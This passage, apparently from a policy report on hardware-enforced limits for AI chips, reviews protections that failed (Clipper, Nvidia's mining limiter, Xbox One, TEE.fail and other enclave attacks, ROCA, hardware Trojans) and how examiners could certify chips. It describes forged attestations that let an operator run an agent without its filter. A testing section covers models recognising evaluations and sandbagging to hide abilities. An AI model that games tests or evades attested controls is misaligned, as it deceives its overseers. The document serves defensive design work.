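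Each chip had its own secret unit key *K*. Two agencies each held a share of it, *K*₁ and *K*₂, with *K* = *K*₁ XOR *K*₂. (XOR combines two numbers bit by bit, and one random share alone reveals nothing about *K*.) At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit access field with three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for this call, encrypted with *K* (80 bits)
- a checksum (16 bits)

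Police who intercepted a call would read the serial number, get both shares from the agencies and recover the call's key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the chip at the other end decrypted nothing until it received a field that passed its checks.

The NSA gave samples of a card with a similar chip to Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and agreed that he could publish what he found. He found that the chip barely enforced its rule. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify that the field contained the real key for the call. It could test only the checksum, which has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. A made-up field, useless to the police, would therefore pass about once in 65,536 tries, which Blaze calls "a very low barrier even in 1993".

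Blaze exploited a flaw in the protocol through the card's ordinary interface, without opening the chip. A checksum longer than 16 bits would have made guessing impractical. At an assumed 1,000 tries a second, trying every 16-bit value takes about a minute, while trying every 64-bit value would take more than 500 million years.

The makers played down the finding. An AT&T spokesman, quoted in an article archived by the digital-rights group EFF, argued that the telephone version was different because its users could not access the field. In a June 1994 reply, NIST maintained that the technology met its basic design objective and pointed out that using it was voluntary.

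By then the chip had many political opponents. Critics asked why criminals would buy encryption that the government had announced it could read, who would guard the database of keys, and why anyone should trust a cipher designed in secret. In a *Wired* article quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005), the writer John Perry Barlow called the chip an attempt to "establish imperial control over cyberspace".

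The Clipper chip also cost more than software, which could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even if the chip's check had been sound, and by the end of the 1990s the government had abandoned it and relaxed the export rules. Encryption has also hardly caused the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. In the year before Blaze wrote, US investigators reported 3,194 wiretaps, and encryption did not keep them from the evidence in any of those cases.

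An AI licensing scheme could repeat the technical mistake wherever one device has to accept a statement it can't verify. For example, if the pharmacy's computer checks only the format of the care robot's certificate, a robot with no working rules can pass the check.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining failed much faster, and Nvidia caused the first failure. In early 2021 miners were buying graphics cards in bulk to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people for repetitive calculations. Nvidia wanted its new $329 card, the RTX 3060, to go to gamers, so it built the card to recognize Ethereum mining and run it at half speed. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told the press that the limit was "not just a driver thing". It relied on a secure handshake between the chip, the card's firmware and the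 driver, the software that lets a computer use the card.

Nvidia's RTX 3060, a graphics card with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining speed, went on sale in late February 2021. On March 16, Tyson (2021) reported in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* that a test version of Nvidia's own driver removed the limit. Notebookcheck reports that the driver nearly doubled mining speed, from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million.

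Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found many copies already online. Later attacks came from outside Nvidia, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. The limiter lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

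The handshake may have worked as Nvidia designed it, since it could confirm that a driver came from Nvidia, and this one did. The mistake was in how Nvidia released the software, which no enclosure would have prevented. The care robot's maker would face the same risk, because its engineers need a software version without the force limit to calibrate the gripper. If test chips and sold chips accept the same signatures, one mistaken upload could remove the limit in every home. Giving the test chips a separate key would prevent that particular accident.

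The limiter also covered only Ethereum, a gap that no driver caused. Tyson notes that some early reports of a "hack" came from miners who were earning a different currency, which the limiter did not restrict. Rules that depend on detecting one kind of computation on an accelerator have the same weakness, since an operator may find another computation that serves the same purpose.

### The Xbox One

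Microsoft's Xbox One game console is the best-documented example of a protection that held for a long time. It went on sale in November 2013 and for years ran only officially signed games and approved older titles, a restriction that protected game sales from piracy (Windows Report, *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, 2026). Like the care robot, each console was in a private home, where its owner had physical access to it.

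The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of the console's hardware protection at a conference in March 2026, more than 12 years after the console's launch and more than five years after Microsoft began selling its successor. His motive seems to have been mostly research, since by then there was little money in pirating the games.

Gaasedelen used fault induction on the Xbox One, briefly dropping the chip's supply voltage so that it skipped part of its start-up code. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how Gaasedelen had to develop new tools because he couldn't see what the chip was doing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* estimates that the effort took roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts. If each restart took ten seconds, a million would take nearly four months.

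This attack defeated the chip's physical protection. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update, because the code that failed is fixed in the silicon. The damage is limited, though, because repeating the attack requires soldering inside each console, and Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* reports that it does not work on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X.

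The first announced attack came after twelve years. A government or piracy ring that broke in earlier would have had good reason to keep quiet, although widespread piracy would have been hard to hide.

A simple defense against attacks that need many restarts would be for the care robot's chip to keep a permanent count of its starts and require a technician after 20,000. A robot that starts once a day for eight years starts fewer than 3,000 times, so normal use would not reach the limit. An attacker who needed a million tries would need about 50 robots, unless he also found a way to make the chip skip the counting.

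### Confidential computing

The attacks of 2025 are the most relevant to AI because they broke the kind of attestation that many proposals for AI chips rely on. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to keep a customer's program and data secret from the company that runs the machine. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and signs attestations of what is running there. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's accelerators have a confidential mode that works with such a processor.

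All three attacks came from university researchers, who placed a small device, an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

- **Battering RAM** used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. It broke SGX and SEV-SNP.
- **WireTap** broke SGX with equipment for under $1,000 in under 45 minutes.
- **TEE.fail** extended WireTap to newer memory and to TDX and SEV-SNP, at about the same cost. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at about 15 minutes, while a report that Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes calls it a three-minute attack. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which whoever runs the machine already has.

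Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what such attacks really cost. They note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the equipment at around $170,000, and that some companies used this expense to argue that their systems were safe.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. The ciphertext is

*c* = E(*K*, *a*, *m*)

where *K* is the key, *a* is the address and *m* is the data. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always looks the same from outside. Someone watching the connection can therefore recognize repeated values and gradually learn secrets without ever having *K*. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this with a value that changed on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the protection on server chips to increase the encrypted memory from 512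 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

The TEE.fail team extracted a key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status, which let them sign any attestation. They also got a system to accept a different computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. They then ran AI software with no protection while passing every check.

With a forged attestation, the operator could get the key to the purchasing agent's encrypted weights and run the agent without its message filter. An inspector checking the data center remotely might also see a perfect record from machines running different software from what they report.

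Both makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) noted that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and did not plan to list the flaw in the public vulnerability catalog. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

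That position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, whose data sits in a guarded building run by a company with a reputation to lose. It doesn't work for a value constraint, because the operator may be the attacker. A constraint built on today's confidential computing would depend on protection that the product's makers don't claim to provide.

### Further findings and partial fixes in 2026

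Physical attacks improved in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap interposer that can be installed in minutes and drops selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps data secret but doesn't verify that it is current. The team used this to forge TDX attestations. Earlier devices for the same type of memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory down.

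Other teams' attacks needed no physical access. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which corrupts the routing of data inside AMD processors while they start up. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and change protected memory and to forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). In September, *Mior (2026)* demonstrated a related attack with much the same effect. In November, *SKYFALL* showed that data can leak out of protected environments through the processor's cache.

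The most worrying of these for a licensing scheme is the attack in Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. AMD wanted to make sure that a chip running old, flawed firmware couldn't pass itself off as up to date. Each chip therefore starts from a root seed *s*₂₅₅ and computes a chain of lower ones:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, which nobody can run backward. In simplified form, firmware of security version *v* gets a signing key based on *s*ᵥ. Someone who breaks version 5 can work out the seeds for versions 4 and below but not for version 6. The scheme is sound as long as the root seed stays secret.

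Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's first generation of these processors using only software, which let them sign as any version. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to extract it. They got in through a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. When they reported the fuse problem, AMD replied that it needed no action because the attack depended on that earlier flaw. This is a poor answer for chips still in use, because the flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change.

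Attestation can also fail when every chip works properly. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. A customer can check a genuine server and still send data to a different, malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

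Chipmakers have made some progress on fixes. Intel recommends a mode on its newer server processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates that the company issued against another physical attack, even though that attack was outside its stated scope. But fixing the underlying weakness in memory encryption requires new circuits, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

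Sakurai proposes proving who has custody of the machine. The organization that runs it signs a certificate for the processor's unique identity number, and the customer checks that the same number appears in the attestation. This adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker with a stolen key fails the check because the key belongs to a processor that the organization has not certified. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard, sets out a similar statement of ownership that Intel is developing.

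These certificates depend on the organization's guards, and they offer no assurance when the organization itself is the suspect, so a licensing body would need an outside party to sign them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes, comes closer to this. Several independent organizations jointly keep a register of each processor's location, and their members may visit a machine in person before adding it.

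### Where the protections failed

The table sorts these failures by cause. It counts the mining limiter once, for the driver release.

| Failure | What went wrong | Physical access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Protocol: the check was too short | No |
| Mining limiter | Software release: the maker published a driver without the limit | No |
| Xbox One | Seal: voltage faults during start-up | Yes |
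| Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop | Memory connection: exposed, with weak encryption | Yes |
| AMD's 2026 firmware bulletin | Firmware | Yes |
| Fabricked, *Mior* | Firmware: start-up checks missed a false configuration | No |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Firmware and key storage | No |
| *SKYFALL* | Processor circuits: data leaked through the cache | No |
| Attested connections | Protocol | No |

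Seven of the 13 failures came from mistakes in protocol, key handling, firmware or other software. Only the Xbox One attack clearly defeated a chip's own physical defenses. The four memory attacks bypassed the processor through a connection that was never enclosed.

The sample is far from random. Several of the attacks hit one AMD product line, and researchers can study software more cheaply than hardware. The sample also includes no attack on an enclosure with a mesh and automatic erasure of keys, so it gives little evidence of how long one would last. It does suggest that if a maker spends the whole security budget on the enclosure, attackers will probably get in through a mistake somewhere else. Examiners have found such mistakes even in certified products, as the next section describes.

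### How far the cases apply to AI chips

AI chips would be harder to protect in some ways. None of the published equipment costs exceeds $1,000, and a state could spend thousands of times that to steal one leading model. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of their processors, so a state could obtain them through a secret legal order without attacking the chip. This is speculation, but a licensing body should ask any maker about it.

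Physical attacks at least have to be repeated. Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers. If the operator used one stolen key to sign for all of them, a careful verifier would notice that 1,250 machines shared an identity. The operator would then need a key from each server. At 15 minutes each, extracting them would take about 312 hours, or eight weeks for one technician. A determined company could do that, but it would be hard to keep every employee from talking. A software flaw is more dangerous because the operator could exploit it on every server in one night.

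Accelerators also have a physical advantage over the processors defeated in 2025, because their main memory usually sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket where someone could insert an interposer. But TEE.fail got past Nvidia's attestation without touching an accelerator's memory, by attacking the host processor next to it. The seal therefore has to cover every chip whose signature the check depends on, not just the accelerator.

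Designs can improve, as the later Xbox models show. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI chips. In the press release, carried in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD says the chips protect critical information against sophisticated physical attacks. They belong to a series for devices outside the data center, so they might suit a robot. A press release is weak evidence, though, and the chips would have to withstand years of attacks by outsiders to earn a record like the Xbox One's.

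The care robot's gate has a fair chance of matching that record. Like a console, it comes from one company that controls the whole device, and it needs to run only a small amount of signed code. Protection that lasted 12 years would cover the robot's expected eight. A data center's processor, by contrast, has to run many customers' software under an operator who controls the rest of the machine, and its protections have failed repeatedly in the past two years. It would be unwise to accept a remote attestation as proof that the purchasing agent's rules are in force unless someone independent of the operator has also inspected the servers.

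## Examining a chip before it is licensed

Several of the failures in the previous section began as mistakes that someone could have found before the product went on sale. The Clipper chip's checksum, for example, was too short from the day the NSA designed it. An examiner tries to find such mistakes while the maker can still fix them. For the care robot's gate, the examination would go in this order:

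1. Read the specification, and ask whether the rules cover the harms they are meant to prevent.
2. Review the design, including the circuits, the firmware and the way the chip makes its keys.
3. Check that the manufactured chip matches the design.
4. Attack the chip in a laboratory.
5. Test the robot with its planner and its gate working together.
6. Follow the chip from the factory to the house, so that nobody can alter or swap it on the way.

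### Reading the specification and reviewing the design

The care robot's force rule was "Cut power to the gripper when its force sensor reads more than 40 newtons." An examiner would ask what happens if the sensor's cable comes loose. If a disconnected sensor reads zero, the chip can follow its rule exactly and still let the gripper squeeze as hard as its motor allows. One more line would fix this by handing the gripper to the fallback controller if the motor is working hard and the sensor still reads zero.

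The examiner also has to notice what the specification leaves out. The security researcher Janovsky explains in a set of slides that under Common Criteria, the vendor makes claims about all or only part of a product. The robot's maker could get a certificate for the gate's signature check alone. The certificate would be accurate, but the family would learn nothing from it about the gripper. To prevent this, the licensing body should write the list of claims itself.

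Examiners need the source code for the design review, and the best-known failure of certification happened partly because they didn't get it. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library was in identity cards, passports and laptops, and in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria.

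The flaw was in how the chip made keys for RSA, a common signature method. The chip picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* = *pq*. The method is safe only if nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Probably to save time, the library built each prime from a formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed, known number, *k* and *a* are random, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. *M* was almost as large as *p*, which left little room for randomness. Each 256-bit prime in a 512-bit key had only 99 bits of randomness. For a 2,048-bit key, the usual length at the time, an attacker with only the public key could find the secret key in at most 100 years on a single processor core, or in less than four days on 10,000 rented cores.

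Infineon gave the certifiers only the compiled library, not the source code. Nemec and colleagues couldn't read the code in any form, but they found the flaw by generating many keys on the cards and studying their statistics. Examiners could have done the same, so they should test a chip's output even when they have the source. Reused certificates made the problem worse. Janovsky traces how one certificate affected by ROCA had served as the basis for others.

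Estonia had the most at stake, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to thousands of services. The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on November 3, 2017, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The commonly quoted figure of 750,000 comes from the first count, in late August, which the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna reported as "nearly 750,000". The authority's later review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), rounds the number of flawed cards to 800,000 and puts the worldwide total at a billion chips or more. Estonia knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

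By the end of March 2018, cardholders had renewed 494,000 cards, many of them from home computers. The review credits remote updating and the inclusion of more than one cryptographic library in the cards' firmware. A sealed chip should likewise carry a second, independent signature method, because a single flaw could otherwise leave a whole fleet of robots without a trustworthy one. The warning system worked badly, however. Infineon, the chip's maker, had known about the flaw since February 2017, but Estonia learned of it from the researchers.

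### Does the chip match the design?

Most companies that design chips send their design files to another company's factory. Someone who alters the files on the way, or the masks the factory uses to print the circuits, can change the chip without the designer knowing. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan.

Two demonstrations show how small a Trojan can be. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) altered the design of an Intel random-number generator by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give each region of silicon its electrical behavior. They left the wiring as it was. The altered generator would produce keys that an attacker could guess, yet it would pass its built-in self-test and a standard set of randomness tests. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) added an analog circuit that can be as small as a single logic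 gate. It stays dormant until an unlikely series of events, then gives the attacker control of the processor. They had a chip made with this circuit, and the attack worked. If the care robot's gate contained something similar, it could pass every test of the force rule and fail only when someone sent the trigger.

Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan and that every example came from academia. This is somewhat reassuring, but a good Trojan is by definition hard to find. They thought an attacker's main difficulty would be learning the design and the test procedure.

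This complicates the case for open designs, which Petrie and colleagues consider necessary if rival states are to trust the same chip. The leading example is OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google and several partners began in 2019. Anyone can review its design, which makes a mistake like ROCA harder to miss. But publishing the design gives a dishonest factory employee the information that would otherwise be hard to get. Openness still seems worthwhile on balance, because a state could probably steal a closed design anyway, and outside reviewers would be unable to check it.

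A buyer can't tell from an open design what the factory built, so examiners also have to look at the silicon. Infrared light passes through silicon and leaves the chip intact, but the images are too coarse to show the smallest structures. X-rays show finer detail, but the sharpest X-ray methods need a particle accelerator. Stripping the chip down and photographing it with an electron microscope is more practical, but this destroys the chip.

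Examiners then need something to compare the photographs with, such as a "golden chip" that they already trust. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes this layer-by-layer comparison as workable only for a small number of chips. Comparing the photographs with the design files is safer, because a golden chip from the same factory may contain the same Trojan.

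Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes the best public test of that approach. The researchers had four finished chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. They couldn't alter the chips, so a colleague made 40 small changes to the plans, and the rest of the team looked for mismatches and found 37. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, the small standard blocks that carry out logic. The method also raised 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. At that rate, a simple gate with 100,000 cells would produce about 33 false alarms, which one engineer could check by hand, while an accelerator with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000.

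In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the Bochum team's photographs and found a problem that may remain even with cleaner images of the same kind, which the team had hoped would fix the misses. Their improved method caught every planted change, but each of the four chips' cell libraries contained cells that look the same and do different things. Many of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. Look-alikes were most common at 28 nanometers. An attacker who swapped only look-alikes could escape this kind of inspection. Dorschel and colleagues designed a working backdoor that does so and put it in Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses.

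Designers can avoid this problem by identifying the look-alike cells in advance and not using them. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to add very little to a chip's size and not to slow it much. A licensing body could require it. The body could also favor older manufacturing processes for the robot's gate, which doesn't need tiny transistors. Leading accelerators have features much smaller than 28 nanometers, so they are probably harder to inspect than any chip in these tests.

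*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants, so changes to them are easier to detect than first thought. Examiners may need up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of wiring. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes building a detector for analog Trojans into the chip. However, a factory willing to alter the chip can also alter any built-in detector.

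### How many chips to destroy

If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same change, so examining one chip thoroughly may be enough to find it. Sampling matters when only some chips are bad, for instance because an employee slipped an altered batch into the production run.

The formula for inspecting seals, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies here, with *p* as the fraction of bad chips. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, examiners need

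*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is 298.1, so they need 299 chips. The table gives other cases and what the chips would cost if they were accelerators at $30,000 each, the price assumed earlier. It excludes the cost of the laboratory's work, which would add a great deal.

| Bad chips | Chips to destroy | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About $9 million |
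| 0.1% | 2,995 | About $90 million |
| One chip in 100,000 | 95,000 | About $2.9 billion |

These numbers are right only if examiners recognize every bad chip they open. If they recognized only 37 in 40, as in the Bochum test, they would need 323 chips instead of 299 at the 1 percent level. If the attacker used cells that look the same as the originals under the microscope, no sample would be large enough.

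The last row shows why sampling will probably miss a single targeted chip. A sample of 299 from a fleet of 100,000 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it, and examiners can't raise that chance much without destroying most of the fleet they are trying to protect. Like inspections for tampering, sampling works mainly against large-scale cheating.

The maker can at least make it harder to target a particular customer by assigning chips to customers by lottery after the chips leave the factory. An attacker in the factory then can't know which chip will go into which robot, and would have to alter many chips to reach one house. Inspecting a sample is much more likely to reveal tampering on that scale. The lottery doesn't prevent someone from swapping the chip during delivery.

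### Attacking the chip in a laboratory

Laboratory testers try the methods from the previous two sections, such as dropping the voltage at a critical moment or measuring radio emissions while the chip signs something. Their record on certified chips is mixed. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts a secret key from Infineon's security chips by measuring their emissions for a few minutes. The flaw, a calculation whose duration depended on secret data, had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

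If each of those evaluations had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. So either each evaluation's chance was far lower than 10 percent or the evaluations shared blind spots, and probably both, since evaluators often rely on earlier work on the same component. Another evaluation of the same kind would therefore add little. A licensing body would learn more by paying a different laboratory to try to break the chip any way it can, without a checklist.

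Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and even those that pay rewards for reported flaws seldom offer more than $100,000. An accelerator that guards a leading AI model is worth much more than that to a thief.

The robot's maker should also give the laboratory an unlocked version of the gate, so that the testers can run their own software on it. NinjaLab had this kind of access to a programmable card with a similar chip, and worked out the method there before using it on a locked security key. The unlocked version needs its own signing keys, as do the test chips discussed earlier.

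### Testing the agent and the chip together

A gate and a planner can each pass their own tests and still work badly together, which only a test of the whole robot would reveal. Suppose the gate blocks a command to press harder on the man's shoulder, the planner responds with a slightly weaker one, and this repeats 50 times a second. The arm may shake against him at 39 newtons, just below the limit.

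A product may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The laboratory tests had measured the exhaust correctly, and researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy only by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

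Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Across random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that models distinguishing tests from real use had become more common.

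Recognizing a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that when it suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in one of its models, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A dishonest maker could also train a model to do badly on tests to hide a dangerous ability. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against such training "a very difficult open problem".

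The gate makes part of this problem easier. To test the force rule, examiners can disconnect the planner and send the gate millions of bad commands themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the planner would have recognized the test. This is a strong argument for putting as much as possible into simple limits on the chip. The gate's maker could still cheat by writing firmware that recognizes a laboratory test, as Volkswagen did. To detect this, examiners need the source code and a way to confirm that the firmware on sold chips was built from it.

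Examiners have no such help with the door rule, because it depends on how the planner behaves around a man who wants to leave. They need their own version of the road test. They could buy robots anonymously, place them with volunteers, and compare the gates' logs with those from the laboratory. If the gate blocks one command in 10,000 in the laboratory but one in 500 in homes, either the planner behaves differently in homes or the laboratory tests were too easy. The purchasing agent is easier to test this way, since examiners can mix invented suppliers into a real day's orders. The invented suppliers must look ordinary, or the agent may treat them more carefully than real ones.

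### From the factory to the user

Estonia's cards also had a problem in the last step. A card's secret key is safest if the chip makes the key itself and never releases it. The researcher Arnis Paršovs suspected that the cards' manufacturer had instead made some keys outside the chips. The newspaper Postimees reported that investigators later confirmed this for 74,581 cards. The authorities took nearly 18 months to verify the claim. Anyone who kept a copy of such a key could have used the owner's identity without the card or its PIN, though nobody reported a case. Because the problem was in how the keys were made and not in the chip's design, examining the chips under a microscope would not have found it.

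For the care robot, an examiner should therefore watch the gates make their keys at the factory and check that only the public halves leave the chip. After that, the main danger is substitution. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of AI chips from manufacture until destruction. That could work for data centers, where the purchasing agent runs. Robots are too scattered, so it would be more practical for examiners to buy some from ordinary shops, since a maker that chose the samples could send its best ones. The examiners would then compare the robots with the approved design, including a hash of the firmware, much as gambling regulators check slot machines.

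### Time and cost

The clearest public record of certification times is for FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Modules In Process* lists the stages. An accredited laboratory tests the product and submits its documents, NIST collects a fee, and the submission waits for a reviewer, who sends comments to the laboratory. NIST issues the certificate after a final check.

Most of the time is spent waiting. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Amazon security module spent at least 377 days on NIST's list before reaching the final stage in June 2026, about 330 of them waiting for a review. sec-certs' record for an Intel module shows that it took at least 341 days, 250 of them spent waiting. Neither figure includes the laboratory testing beforehand. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. NIST's own fee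 is a small part of that, between $16,000 and $19,000 for a full submission, depending on the security level (NIST, 2026).

The cause is mostly a shortage of reviewers. In an October talk, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules on the list, about 15 staff across the program, and seven certificates issued in August and September. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

NIST has tried to shorten the wait partly by checking less. In 2024 it issued interim certificates that required a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of the usual five (atsec, *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, 2024). According to Lawlor, these did not shorten the wait much, and NIST then planned narrower reviews for some simpler modules. It is also trying to automate parts of the process (atsec, *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, 2026). A licensing body for AI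 chips would face the same pressure to check less, and would need enough examiners before it made a license compulsory.

Common Criteria has no comparable public queue, because makers negotiate the schedule and price with private laboratories. As a rough guide, evaluating a chip at the higher levels commonly takes a year or more and costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Leading AI developers release new models every few months. If the purchasing agent's model had to wait as long as Amazon's module did, it would be several versions out of date by the time anyone could use it, and companies would be tempted to run a newer, unapproved model. A year's wait matters much less for the chip, which will be in use for years. This suggests examining the chip slowly and thoroughly, and each new model quickly, with tests limited to what the new model could change.

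### What to examine again after an update

FIPS already separates small changes from large ones. NIST charges $5,500 to review an update and $2,500 for several lesser kinds of change. A similar scheme for the care robot might look like this:

| What changed | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| A limit, within a range already approved | The signature, and a short test of that rule |
| The planner's model | The robot as a whole, but not the gate's hardware |
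| The wording of a rule, or a new rule | The specification, then the robot as a whole |
| The gate's firmware | The changed code, laboratory attacks on what it affects, then the robot as a whole |
| The sensors or the gripper | The specification, since its numbers may no longer fit, then the robot as a whole |
| The gate's circuits, masks or factory | Everything from the design onward |

The second row covers small updates too. Even a small adapter can change the model's behavior, so examiners can't judge an update by its size. Every retrained planner needs the full set of joint tests, preferably with new scenarios, because the developer may have trained on the old ones. The force rule needs less attention, since it holds whatever the planner does.

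Firmware is the hardest case because updates can be urgent. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months. If each took 377 days to certify, about four would be awaiting certification at any time. EUCLEAK caused a similar delay on a small scale. Infineon already had a patch when NinjaLab published the attack, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch hadn't yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Customers who needed a certificate had to choose between a certified library with a known flaw and a patched one that wasn't certified. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products with German certificates later had to be recertified with updated software.

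A licensing body therefore needs a fast route for security fixes. Two examiners might read the changed lines within days and approve the fix for a few months while the full examination continues. A maker could label an ordinary update as urgent to avoid scrutiny, so the fast route should accept only changes that repair a named flaw. The better protection is to keep the gate's firmware so small that it rarely needs changing.

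As with the Xbox One, no update can repair a flaw in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, a licensing body that found a serious flaw after sale would face great pressure to leave the chips in service. Examiners should spend most of their time on the parts that nobody can change later, even if that delays the first sale.

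## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing a license on the chip

A licensing body that finds a serious flaw after sale needs a way to stop chips that people already own. Most designs make the chip stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to run, because an owner could block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip and keeping it in a shielded room. The permission is an operating license, a small signed file that lets one chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. It is separate from the body's approval of the chip's design, which covers every copy of the product.

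O'Gara and colleagues say any on-chip licensing scheme needs three parts: the license, a meter that measures the chip's use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid license. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Ansari mentions a hardware example, Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks chip features.

### A license that works offline

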